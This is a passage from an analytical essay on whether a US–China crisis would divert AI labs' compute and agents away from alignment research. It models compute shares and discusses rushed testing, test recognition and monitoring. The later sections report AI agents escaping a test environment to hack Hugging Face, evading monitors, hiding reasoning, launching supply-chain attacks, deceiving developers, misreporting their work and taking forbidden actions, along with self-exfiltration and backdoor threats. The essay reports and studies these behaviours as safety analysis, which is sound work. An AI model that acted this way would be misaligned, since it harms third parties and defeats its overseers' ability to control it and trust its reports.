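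By July GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards 2026). These agents are probably very different from a laboratory's research agents. In September one official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil users could not connect their own software to its models, and that he could not build agents there. He said that at home, with a Claude subscription, he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. A military with secure access to good agents would have less need for a laboratory's agents, but on this evidence the Pentagon doesn't have that access yet.

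Maven will outlast the war. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the department to make it a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, which would give it a formal place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. The department also wants more secure compute. According to the War Department, Hegseth announced plans in January for data centers on military land. In September Mazol said the Pentagon was asking Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", which would build government-owned, contractor-run data centers and put compute in important regions and in containers near the front.

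The Pentagon also plans to let companies train models on classified data in secure facilities, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Pentagon intends to test this first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Training would require more of the companies' expertise than running a finished model does, and their staff with security clearances might have to help.

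A lack of money could slow these plans. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, counts two White House directives from June among the most ambitious on AI in American history, but doubts that the funding matches the strategy. If Congress pays for AI Arsenal, the shortage of secure chips will be less of a barrier to diversion. New government chips might protect alignment research, because officials would not need to ask for a laboratory's chips, or they might disrupt it by giving the laboratory's agents somewhere to do secret work.

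### More use, but no sign of diversion

Plenty of public evidence indicates that the military used commercial models more during the war. Pentagon officials gave figures for users, tokens and targets, and the BBC's anonymous sources independently described Claude's use in Maven. The models were existing products or government versions of them, which the Pentagon obtained through contracts.

No public evidence shows that the war diverted a laboratory's compute from research. The closest case is the dispute over xAI's data center in Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued to stop the gas turbines that power it, and in June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit as a threat to national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026). In his declaration, Stanley compared xAI's computing capacity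 to munitions production. He warned that "limited reserve compute capability" could severely affect Pentagon tools, as quoted in The Executive Brief's *DOJ intervenes to halt NAACP Clean Air Act case*.

The government was trying to keep that data center running and did not ask xAI to move chips from research to military work. But an official who thinks of a laboratory's chips as a munitions plant might well ask for more chips in a larger war.

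There is also no public evidence that any laboratory took research agents off alignment work to help with the war. Anthropic rapidly expanded its use of agents in AI research between February and August, and it published studies of automated alignment research in April and August. A large diversion at Anthropic is therefore unlikely, but this is weak evidence about other laboratories. Laboratories publish little about how they assign their agents, so a small or secret reassignment could easily have gone unnoticed.

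The evidence therefore supports Premise 2 well for models but hardly at all for research agents. The Pentagon quickly got the commercial AI it wanted in wartime, but it mostly needed help reading images and reports, which released models could do. A crisis with China would create much more demand for finding and fixing software flaws, which is closer to what research agents do. In May, two months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Michael suggested that the government already saw this work as a special case. He called Anthropic's cyber-focused Mythos model "a separate national security moment" that agencies were handling across the government, because it was so good at finding and patching vulnerabilities.

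## Whether alignment research would bear the cost

A laboratory that agrees to run agents for the military has to find chips for them. It can take chips from customers, capability research or alignment research, or it can add new ones. According to premise 3 of the diversion argument, much of the loss would fall on alignment research. That isn't obvious, because alignment research uses only a small part of a laboratory's compute, and slowing capability research would give alignment researchers more time.

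Using new compute for the military and cyber work would take none from the laboratory's existing teams, but new compute is slow to arrive. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and, when demand exceeds it, buys short-term compute, which "typically carries a higher cost per unit". A government could afford the higher price, but it would be bidding against other agencies and laboratories, and a war over Taiwan could stop the factories that make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

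Chips already on order would help more. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing that the company's quarterly spending on compute rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, doubling every six months. If a laboratory's compute grew that fast and the military took a fifth of it, the rest would grow back to the old total in about two months (0.8 × 2^(t/6) = 1 when t = 1.9 months). Researchers would then have as many chips as before the crisis, but fewer than they had planned on. Gan treats this growth rate as a fast case, because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing laboratories and spending does not measure chips directly.

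### A model of who gives up compute

Gan, an economist, built a model of who should give up compute so that a laboratory can do more safety research, meaning alignment research and related work such as testing. The model does not include a military, but adding one takes only a small change.

The laboratory divides its total compute K into a share x for capability research, a share s for safety research and a share i for customers, with x + s + i = 1. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. Capability F advances at the rate

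rate of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^(1/2)

The factor φ(F) rises with capability because better AI models do research faster. Extra compute has diminishing returns because progress scales with its square root, so halving the compute for capability research slows progress by about 29 percent.

K doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve. Let m be the square root of the new research share divided by the old one. A slowed laboratory passes through the same capability levels as before and gets the same boost from better AI models at each, so φ(F) cancels out of the comparison. The laboratory finishes when its accumulated research effort matches the full-speed total:

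m × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

2^(T/12) − 1 = (2^1.5 − 1)/m

T is the new length of the takeoff period in months.

The three shares are Gan's assumptions, and published accounts suggest that research may take more than half. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). Gan calculates from the filing that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of this spending, and Tom's Hardware estimates that free access took at most 7 percent. That leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use.

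Other estimates that Gan cites vary a good deal. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024, but about half in 2025. These figures are in dollars rather than chips, and they include safety work.

The safety share is even less certain. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in a sample week in July, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.com. If that held for all of the 66 percent of compute that went to research, safety work took about 4 percent of all compute, close to Gan's 5 percent. The company called its figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. The figure also covers only one week, and Gan notes that the estimate relied on best-effort labels.

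### If the military took a fifth

Suppose the military takes 20 percent of the laboratory's compute for the whole takeoff period. If all of that comes from capability research, capability research's share falls from 50 to 30 percent, and m is the square root of 0.6, or 0.775. The right-hand side of the equation becomes 1.828/0.775 = 2.36, so 2^(T/12) = 3.36 and T = 21.0 months.

A simple measure of the safety work done is the safety share multiplied by the number of months. At full speed, this gives 5 × 18 = 90 percent-months. The table compares five ways of supplying the military's 20 percent.

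| Who gives up the compute | Safety share | Length in months | Percent-months of safety work | Months of learning under Gan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 5% | 18.0 | 90 | 18.0 |
| All uses, in proportion | 4% | 19.3 | 77 | 18.3 |
| All research, in proportion | 3.2% | 20.6 | 66 | 18.5 |
| Capability research | 5% | 21.0 | 105 | 21.0 |
| Safety research (all 5 points) and customers (15) | 0% | 18.0 | 0 | 9.0 |

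Diversion can give alignment research more time if the military takes chips from capability research, because those chips would otherwise have sped up the arrival of dangerous systems. The safety team then keeps its 5 percent of the chips and has three more months before the most capable systems arrive, so it gets about a sixth more work done than it would have without the crisis.

Safety research can lose only about a seventh of its compute before the extra time stops making up for the loss. If capability research lost 19.3 percentage points of compute and safety research lost 0.7, the takeoff period would last 20.8 months and the safety team would do about 90 percent-months of work, no more than at full speed. If all research shrank in proportion, safety work would fall by 27 percent, even though capability research would lose ten times as much compute as safety research.

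The last column of the table is more optimistic because it uses Gan's assumption about how safety knowledge grows. Half the usual learning continues with no dedicated compute at all, for instance from studying AI models already in use. The other half depends on the square root of the safety share:

months of learning = T × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/5)), with s in percent

Under this rule, a proportional cut does no harm, and even eliminating the safety team's compute only halves the learning. That may be reasonable for safety research done mostly by people, but it is less plausible for automated alignment research, where agents need compute both to work and to run experiments. The count of percent-months therefore matters more as alignment research gets closer to full automation.

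Percent-months are also flawed because they give a month at the start the same weight as one at the end, when the laboratory has about eight times as many chips. Measured in compute, safety research gains 47 percent if capability research takes the cut and loses 11 percent if all research is cut in proportion. The gain depends on chips arriving throughout the crisis. If deliveries stopped, the extra months at the end would provide much less compute.

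The delay is shorter if capability research starts with a larger share. With shares closer to Anthropic's accounts, for example 62 percent for capability research, 4 percent for safety and 34 percent for everything else, taking 20 points from capability research lengthens the takeoff period to 20.3 months. The safety team then gains an eighth instead of a sixth.

Most crises would also be shorter than 18 months. Suppose this one lasts for the first six months of the takeoff period, and the laboratory then gets its chips back. If the chips come from capability research, the delay is just over half a month and the safety team does about 93 percent-months of work. If all research shrinks in proportion, the total is 82. If safety research loses all its chips for six months and the rest come from those serving customers, the total is 60. A short crisis can therefore take about 30 percent-months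 from alignment research in the worst case, ten times the 3 it can add in the best.

The extra time also has a drawback. Gan distinguishes the danger of moving to a more capable AI model from the danger of keeping an existing one in use, which grows the longer it runs. Slowing down leaves the first unchanged and adds to the second. At the allocation Gan examines most closely, slowing capability research reduces the overall danger only if safety research is at least about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes. Nobody has measured how productive it is. The takeoff period is also an imperfect stand-in for the alignment window, which may already have opened and could close before AI outperforms human experts at nearly everything.

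### Which use would give way

The case that helps alignment research most is unattractive to a government. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival in AI. A three-month delay would use up a large part of that lead. In a confrontation with that rival, officials who thought a more capable model might decide the outcome would want to protect capability research above everything else. If the rival were also diverting its research compute, both countries would slow down, but neither could be sure that the other had.

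Anthropic's incentives are mixed. It earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from compute that cost $2.4 billion to run for customers, or almost $7 for each dollar of compute. Diverting the chips that serve customers would lose revenue at once, while pausing experiments would lose none until later. But Gan infers from the same filing that the company seems to value another unit of research compute more than the revenue from selling it, since it keeps most of its compute in research while customers go short.

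Both could be right over different periods. A company may favor research when it plans a year's compute and still find research the easiest work to interrupt when it needs compute next week. Hindustan Times reports that nearly 12,000 organizations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. Many of them would notice an outage within minutes, whereas a training run can be delayed. Free users are easier to limit. If they use close to the 7 percent maximum, cutting them off would supply about a third of the military's 20 percent, and the laboratory would have to find the rest elsewhere.

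If the compute came from research, somebody would have to decide which experiments to pause. Closing the safety team would free only 5 of the 20 points, so it would not go far toward meeting a large, sudden demand. But because safety research is small, cutting it does little visible harm to sales or to the next AI model, which makes it easy to cut. A proportional cut requires the least argument and is probably the most likely result of a sudden demand. In the six-month example, it would reduce safety research by about 9 percent. In a longer crisis, managers would have time to set priorities, and safety research would then depend on having someone to defend it.

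Alignment research would lose more if the government wanted agents in particular. Reuters reports that safety work took 12 percent of the compute for research carried out by AI, twice its share of research compute overall. The figure comes from the same sample week, so it may not be typical. If it is, diverting research agents at random and leaving human-led experiments alone would displace twice as much safety work per chip as cutting all research evenly.

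A laboratory can also lose chips without the government asking it for any. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia capacity from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also supplies Grok to the Pentagon. According to Tom's Hardware, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods end in January and March 2027. At full delivery, the deal costs about $3.1 billion a month, well above Anthropic's entire monthly compute bill in the spring of 2026. In a long crisis, the government could ask SpaceXAI for those chips, and Anthropic would have to decide which of its own work to stop.

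### Promises to protect safety research

A laboratory could promise in advance to reserve a certain amount of compute for safety research. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, when it pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years.

The pledge did badly even without a war. In May 2024 the two leaders of the team responsible, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised amount. OpenAI continued to do alignment research elsewhere in the company. But ordinary commercial competition seems to have been enough to keep OpenAI from meeting the pledge, and a war would add to the pressure.

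OpenAI's promise was also weakly worded. It covered a share of the compute the company had in 2023, and a fixed amount becomes a smaller share as a laboratory grows. If a laboratory's compute doubles every year, 20 percent of today's stock is 5 percent of the stock two years later. A promise meant to last through a crisis would have to specify a share of current compute and whether that share is calculated before or after the military takes its part. With a 5 percent minimum and a 20 percent military demand, safety research would get 5 percent of the original total if the share is calculated before, and 4 percent if after. These are the safety shares in the first two rows of the table.

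Others have proposed legal or industry-wide minimums. Gan cites a 2024 call by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project suggests minimum shares of compute, and its example gives 70 percent to customers and 25 percent to published safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research.

Under those minimums, the effect of a military demand would depend on whether the armed forces counted as a customer. If they did, their 20 percent would fit inside the 70, and civilian customers would lose two sevenths of their compute while safety research lost nothing. If they didn't, capability research could supply only its 5 points, and the laboratory would have to break at least one of the two minimums. Despite the requirement to publish, a government at war might classify safety research that revealed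 weaknesses in its own military agents. The work could continue in secret, but researchers at other laboratories could no longer use it.

Enforcing a minimum for alignment research would be hard even in peacetime. Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training or running an AI model, but distinguishing safety research from capability research is much harder, and some work advances both. Gan notes that Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Managers under pressure could relabel work to meet the minimum on paper. For example, making a coding agent follow orders more reliably might count as alignment research, capability research or weapons development.

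Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a partial remedy. The company intends to keep reporting how it allocates compute, and to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data so they can monitor these figures. An evaluator inside the laboratory might notice within weeks that safety research had lost its chips, but this would not restore them. A government could also ask evaluators without security clearances to leave.

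No war has tested a rule that reserves a minimum share of compute for safety research. The closest current agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. They promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their AI models and to have independent auditors assess their controls. As Gan points out, the accord sets aside no compute for safety research. A legal minimum would at least force the government to suspend a rule before taking chips from safety research, which would give defenders of that research a chance to object. A company's voluntary pledge wouldn't create even that delay. Neither would help much if the leaders of alignment research agreed that it could wait, as the scientists who ran America's wartime research did with basic science.

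### Whether the military would pay for alignment research

The armed forces have their own reasons to want AI models that follow instructions. CNAS argues that the main limit on military AI used to be the models' capability, but that as they improve, the limit "will increasingly become trust". An agent that can run a cyber operation by itself is little use if a commander has to watch its every step. Alignment research could therefore bring a military advantage, and a crisis might increase its funding, as the Second World War did for penicillin.

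The military would have good reason to pay for some alignment research quickly, because an enemy such as China might tamper with an AI model so that it behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger. Anthropic researchers built such models in an experiment that CNAS describes. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior survived further safety training. Many of the tools for finding such sabotage could also find harmful goals that a model had acquired by accident in training.

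CNAS also recommends exercises in which a red team plays a misaligned AI model inside a military system. The team gets whatever access the real model would have, such as email or code, and tries to cause harm without being caught. The results would be useful to a laboratory that runs thousands of agents on its own network.

Other parts of alignment research, such as work on supervising systems far more capable than today's, are much less useful to a commander in a six-month war. Teaching a military agent to deceive or use force only when authorized is a real alignment problem, but solving it might help little with controlling a system that understands its task much better than its supervisors do.

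The Pentagon also seems to prefer accepting the risk. Its AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS quotes this sentence and warns that alignment will matter more as models improve, but that is a forecast, and officials in a crisis may prefer an unreliable agent today to a better one next year. They are most likely to change their minds after a failure that kills Americans or publicly embarrasses the officials themselves.

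So far this demand for alignment research consists mostly of recommendations. CNAS wants the National Science Foundation and military and intelligence research agencies to fund basic alignment research, because it expects competition among laboratories to leave some topics underfunded. Congress has gone further on testing. The defense authorization law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard method for assessing AI models, and the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them. Those requirements should create steady work for people who evaluate AI, though an evaluation can reveal a fault without showing how to fix it.

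New funding would also take time to produce research. A laboratory short of chips can't spend a grant on experiments until it gets more chips, so a crisis could take compute away in the first week and bring alignment funding a year later. The funding would do the most good if it paid for extra chips reserved for alignment research, and the least if it paid alignment researchers to work on the military's problems instead of their own.

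Alignment researchers might be among the first people the government asked for. CNAS proposes giving experts security clearances in advance and keeping them on standby through contracts with AI developers, so the government can mobilize them in an emergency. The plan is sensible for a government that lacks such experts, but if they also direct a laboratory's alignment agents, calling them up for six months would do much the same harm as the dismissals in *AI 2027*.

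### Agents that guard the laboratory's own models

Protecting a laboratory's model weights in wartime is difficult to classify as a gain or a loss for alignment research. The weights would be an obvious target for an enemy, who could steal the finished AI model without paying to train it. The government might ask the laboratory to assign its agents to protect the weights. The agents would search the laboratory's software for flaws, remove access that employees don't need and watch for unusual data transfers.

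Agents are well suited to at least the first of these jobs. According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, including open-source code. Laboratories use much of the same software, so some of this work already protects them.

Moving agents from alignment research to security work diverts them from alignment, but the security work could also help keep AI systems under control. CNAS warns of self-exfiltration, in which an AI model copies itself to outside computers and runs there without its developer's permission. Its operators would then lose most of their power to change it or shut it down. Blocking large outgoing transfers and keeping the model's weights on machines with no internet connection hinder both a spy stealing the model and the model copying itself out.

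Unlike a spy, a research agent already has legitimate access to code and data, so strong outer defenses might do little against one that can approve its own requests. Asking agents to build barriers meant to contain agents is also a problem. CNAS compares using AI in AI research to giving an insider trusted access, and an agent with its own goals could leave a gap that it or its successors might use later. Human engineers, or agents built on another company's model, would have to check the work.

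Theft of the leading AI model's weights could also set alignment research back more than guarding them does. A rival that stole them could erase a lead of four to eight months in a day. The laboratory and its government would then find it much harder to justify slowing capability research for safety, and the rival might remove the model's safeguards. A laboratory that moves a tenth of its alignment agents to security for three months loses about nine days of alignment work, which is worthwhile if it prevents even a small chance of losing several months.

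The argument is weaker for agents that secure ports, power stations or military networks. Those tasks may matter more to the country, but they protect alignment research only indirectly, and the number of agents they could use has no natural limit. If a laboratory agreed to assign a few hundred agents to its own defense, officials might ask for thousands more to defend other systems.

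## Deploying research models with shortened testing

A laboratory's most capable model is usually one it is still testing. A government that wants the best agents during a crisis may therefore ask for a research model, or for a new version that the laboratory has rushed through testing. Premise 4 of the diversion argument is that governments and laboratories would deploy such models. The danger depends on what the missing tests would have found.

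### From research model to release

A laboratory runs capability tests to find out what a model can do and whether any of it is dangerous. It runs alignment tests to check how the model behaves, including whether it keeps to its assigned task and reports its work honestly. Outside evaluators, such as Britain's AISI, repeat some of these tests and add their own. The laboratory then retrains the model to correct faults and adds safeguards. Both steps change the system, so the laboratory has to run many of the tests again.

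OpenAI went through this process with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

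Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the test material had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts had Astra attack a well-defended browser, and it found a way to run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, strengthened its safeguards and began the release on September 3, 27 days after its warning.

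More agents could shorten some of this work, but not all of it:

| Step | What agents can speed up | What still needs time or human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Running thousands of tasks at once | Deciding how much capability is too much |
| Alignment tests | Writing scenarios and reading transcripts | Deciding whether odd behavior is a fault |
| Outside evaluation | Running the evaluators' tests | Arranging access and secure test systems |
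| Retraining | Trying out fixes on small models | The training run, and new tests afterward |
| Safeguards | Attacking filters to find weaknesses | Deciding who gets access, and how soon |

Mistakes in testing can also take weeks to find. On September 22, nearly three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected some health scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had misconfigured the test. People also have to check at least a sample of the agents' judgments because, as CNAS warns, a misaligned model might overlook its successor's faults.

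Astra-class models must now pass alignment tests before OpenAI's employees can use them widely as coding agents, and the company still restricts their use for an initial period afterward. A government that took a model before those tests would be giving military work to a system that OpenAI hadn't yet cleared for wide use by its own employees.

### How much testing finds a rare fault

Suppose a fault appears at random, on average once in every n hours of work, and testers notice it whenever it appears. The chance that it stays hidden for one hour is 1 − 1/n. The chance that it stays hidden for t hours is (1 − 1/n)^t, which is very close to e^(−t/n) when n is large. So

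chance of finding the fault = 1 − e^(−t/n)

If n is 10,000, testing for 20,000 hours has an 86 percent chance of finding the fault, while testing for 2,000 hours has an 18 percent chance. A laboratory that cut its testing from 20,000 hours to 2,000 would therefore have an 82 percent chance of deploying the model without knowing about the fault. If the military then ran 10,000 copies, the fault would appear about once an hour.

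The formula also shows how little testers can conclude from a clean result. They need about 3n hours to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that appears once every n hours on average. If they see nothing in 20,000 hours, they can be fairly confident that the fault appears less than once in 6,700 hours. With only 2,000 clean hours, that limit rises to about once in 670 hours.

Anthropic's 30,000 agents could complete 20,000 agent-hours of testing in 40 minutes, so a crisis would give a laboratory little reason to skip this kind of test. That is a good argument against premise 4, although someone still has to notice the fault when it appears. If reviewers miss half its appearances, the chance of finding it in 20,000 hours of testing falls from 86 to 63 percent.

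A simulation of OpenAI's own coding work gives an idea of real rates. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks. By the same formula, with tasks in place of hours, a 5,000-task test would almost certainly produce at least one flag, while a 500-task test would have only a 27 percent chance of doing so.

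But the 34 flags covered several kinds of behavior. In one case Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard. If a fault caused only one of the 34 flags, a test of 5,000 tasks would have about a 9 percent chance of finding it.

Some faults appear only after a system has run for a long time, so many short tests can't replace a long one. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The cause was a software timing error that grew the longer the system ran, and the battery had been running for about 100 hours. Thousands of one-hour tests would have missed it. Similarly, an AI agent that goes wrong only after weeks on the same network could pass many short tests.

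### When models recognize tests

The formula assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment, which has become harder to defend. CNAS reports that in some alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time, up from less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often.

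Let a be the share of test hours in which the model recognizes the test and hides the fault. Only the remaining hours count:

chance of finding the fault = 1 − e^(−(1 − a)t/n)

If a is 0.8, the 20,000 hours of testing are equivalent to 4,000, and the chance of finding the fault falls from 86 to 33 percent. If a is 1, the chance is zero, and using more agents to run the same tests for longer cannot raise it.

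A model can suspect a test and behave just as it would anyway, so the 80 percent figure doesn't mean that Sonnet 4.5 hid a fault in 80 percent of its tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives evidence that Astra can evade detection. Astra succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to do badly on tests without getting caught, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade detection, and they don't show that it does so on its own.

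They do make monitoring a less dependable substitute for testing. According to The Stack, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay responding to Astra's opacity that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

More realistic tests would help. CNAS wants the government to build test environments that closely imitate national security systems, so that a model is less likely to detect that it is being tested. Agents could write much of the code and fill the imitation network with plausible email. But people with clearances would have to describe the real network, and if the government waited for a crisis to ask them, it would probably have to deploy the model before the test environment was ready.

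### What testing caught and missed in 2026

In July 2026, agents taking an OpenAI cyber test called ExploitGym escaped from the test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They compromised outsiders' accounts on the way, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

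Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the attack. If that is right, much of the danger came from running the agents without those safeguards, as a government might do if it took a research model in a hurry. OpenAI has an interest in making this claim because it reassures customers. But Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never intended to release.

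OpenAI based a new test on the incident. The test gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed to tempt them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

AISI reported on September 28 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into software that other people will install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5, which underwent fewer tests, never carried out such an attack. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers. In some runs it continued after testers told it that anything not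 on their list was out of bounds. It also sometimes reasoned that an action was forbidden and then took it anyway.

AISI had switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have realized that the targets were simulated. A model that attacks a target it believes is simulated could still leave a real one alone. But it would have disobeyed its instructions, and an army can't rely on an agent that obeys only when it believes the consequences are real.

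Astra's results were perfect in OpenAI's test and poor in AISI's, and running OpenAI's test for longer would not have revealed the fault. If the right test triggers the fault in 29.2 percent of runs, ten runs will reveal it about 97 percent of the time. The hard part is thinking of that test, which is the main reason to keep outside evaluators in the process. A government can easily leave them out when it is in a hurry or the work is secret.

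Outside testing risks causing the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests. Evaluators who skipped such precautions to meet a wartime deadline could cause similar incidents.

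Critics also doubt that better scores mean better alignment. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the most serious misbehavior but almost the same number for milder misbehavior. The post takes this as a sign that OpenAI trained away specific misbehaviors without fixing their underlying cause. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if OpenAI had deliberately worked on the worst behavior first.

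The clearest case of testing that worked is OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in October. Internal tests found that the model was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. On September 28 OpenAI said it would not release Astra, even though the model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help and the company was competing fiercely with Anthropic.

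### The pressure to deploy sooner

Seven weeks before the Iran war, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The sentence about accepting "the risks of imperfect alignment" comes from the strategy's "Speed Wins" passage. Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He orders monthly reports on how fast the department deploys AI, but no comparable reports on errors or accidents.

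The memo also calls for removing "blockers", and it lists test and evaluation among them. The wording is ambiguous, and Hegseth may have meant obstacles to testing as well as testing itself. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so officials could easily take it as permission to test less. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, so it can't waive the testing duties in the 2026 defense authorization law, but it could waive department rules that go further. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a Navy strategy has since adopted the same trade-off between speed and alignment.

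The department wants the newest models deployed within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. The laboratory will have finished its own tests by then, so the deadline directly limits only the military's testing. It could still lead the laboratory to shorten its tests, since a company that releases a model earlier can also sell it to the Pentagon earlier.

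Laboratories have loosened their own commitments too. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for this change is that a careful laboratory that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But during a great-power crisis, a laboratory and its government would be least likely to think their lead was large enough to allow a pause.

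Laboratories' actions later in 2026 are more reassuring than the change in that policy. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. In September it stopped training its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its network restrictions to query a public chatbot. OpenAI lost time against commercial rivals by pausing. However, no government was demanding the models for a war, and the attack had already publicly embarrassed the company.

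Safeguards would also come under pressure. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute. If the monitor detects possible misbehavior, ChatGPT users may be able to review the action, but for customers who connect their own software, the task stops. The company acknowledges that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A commander whose agent stopped halfway through an operation would want the monitor off, and so might an official who needed the monitor's chips to run more agents.

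### A shelved model in wartime

A laboratory that shelves a model still has the weights. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI continues to refine the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions. In a war, officials who knew about such a model could ask for it. The Pentagon's 30-day rule applies only to released models, so it wouldn't entitle them to this one, but they could negotiate a separate contract.

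GPT-6.1 would appeal to a wartime government because it needed less help with long tasks and was less likely to give up before finishing, which OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within the limits of a task. Officials at war might weigh the two differently than OpenAI does. Jain also said OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A government could argue that a few dozen trained operators don't need the protection that millions of ChatGPT users do.

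This argument is weak for attacks. An agent that exceeds its authority could break into a neutral country's network or spread an attack beyond its target, and an adversary might mistake the fault for deliberate escalation. If the agent also misreports its actions, the commander can't correct the mistake or explain it to the adversary.

The argument is much stronger for using agents to search the government's own code for flaws. Programmers can confirm a reported flaw without trusting the agent that found it, and they can run the agent on machines with no outside connection. A false report wastes some of their time. A shelved model may even be safer in that role than a newer research model, because testers already know two of its faults and can guard against them.

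So a government could have good reasons to use a shelved model for some defensive work, but it would be hard to limit the model to defense. Once the model has found hundreds of flaws in the army's software, officials will know how well it could find them in an enemy's. The people who objected to its release work for the laboratory, and they may not learn about the new assignment if it is secret.

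### Training a model for harmful tasks

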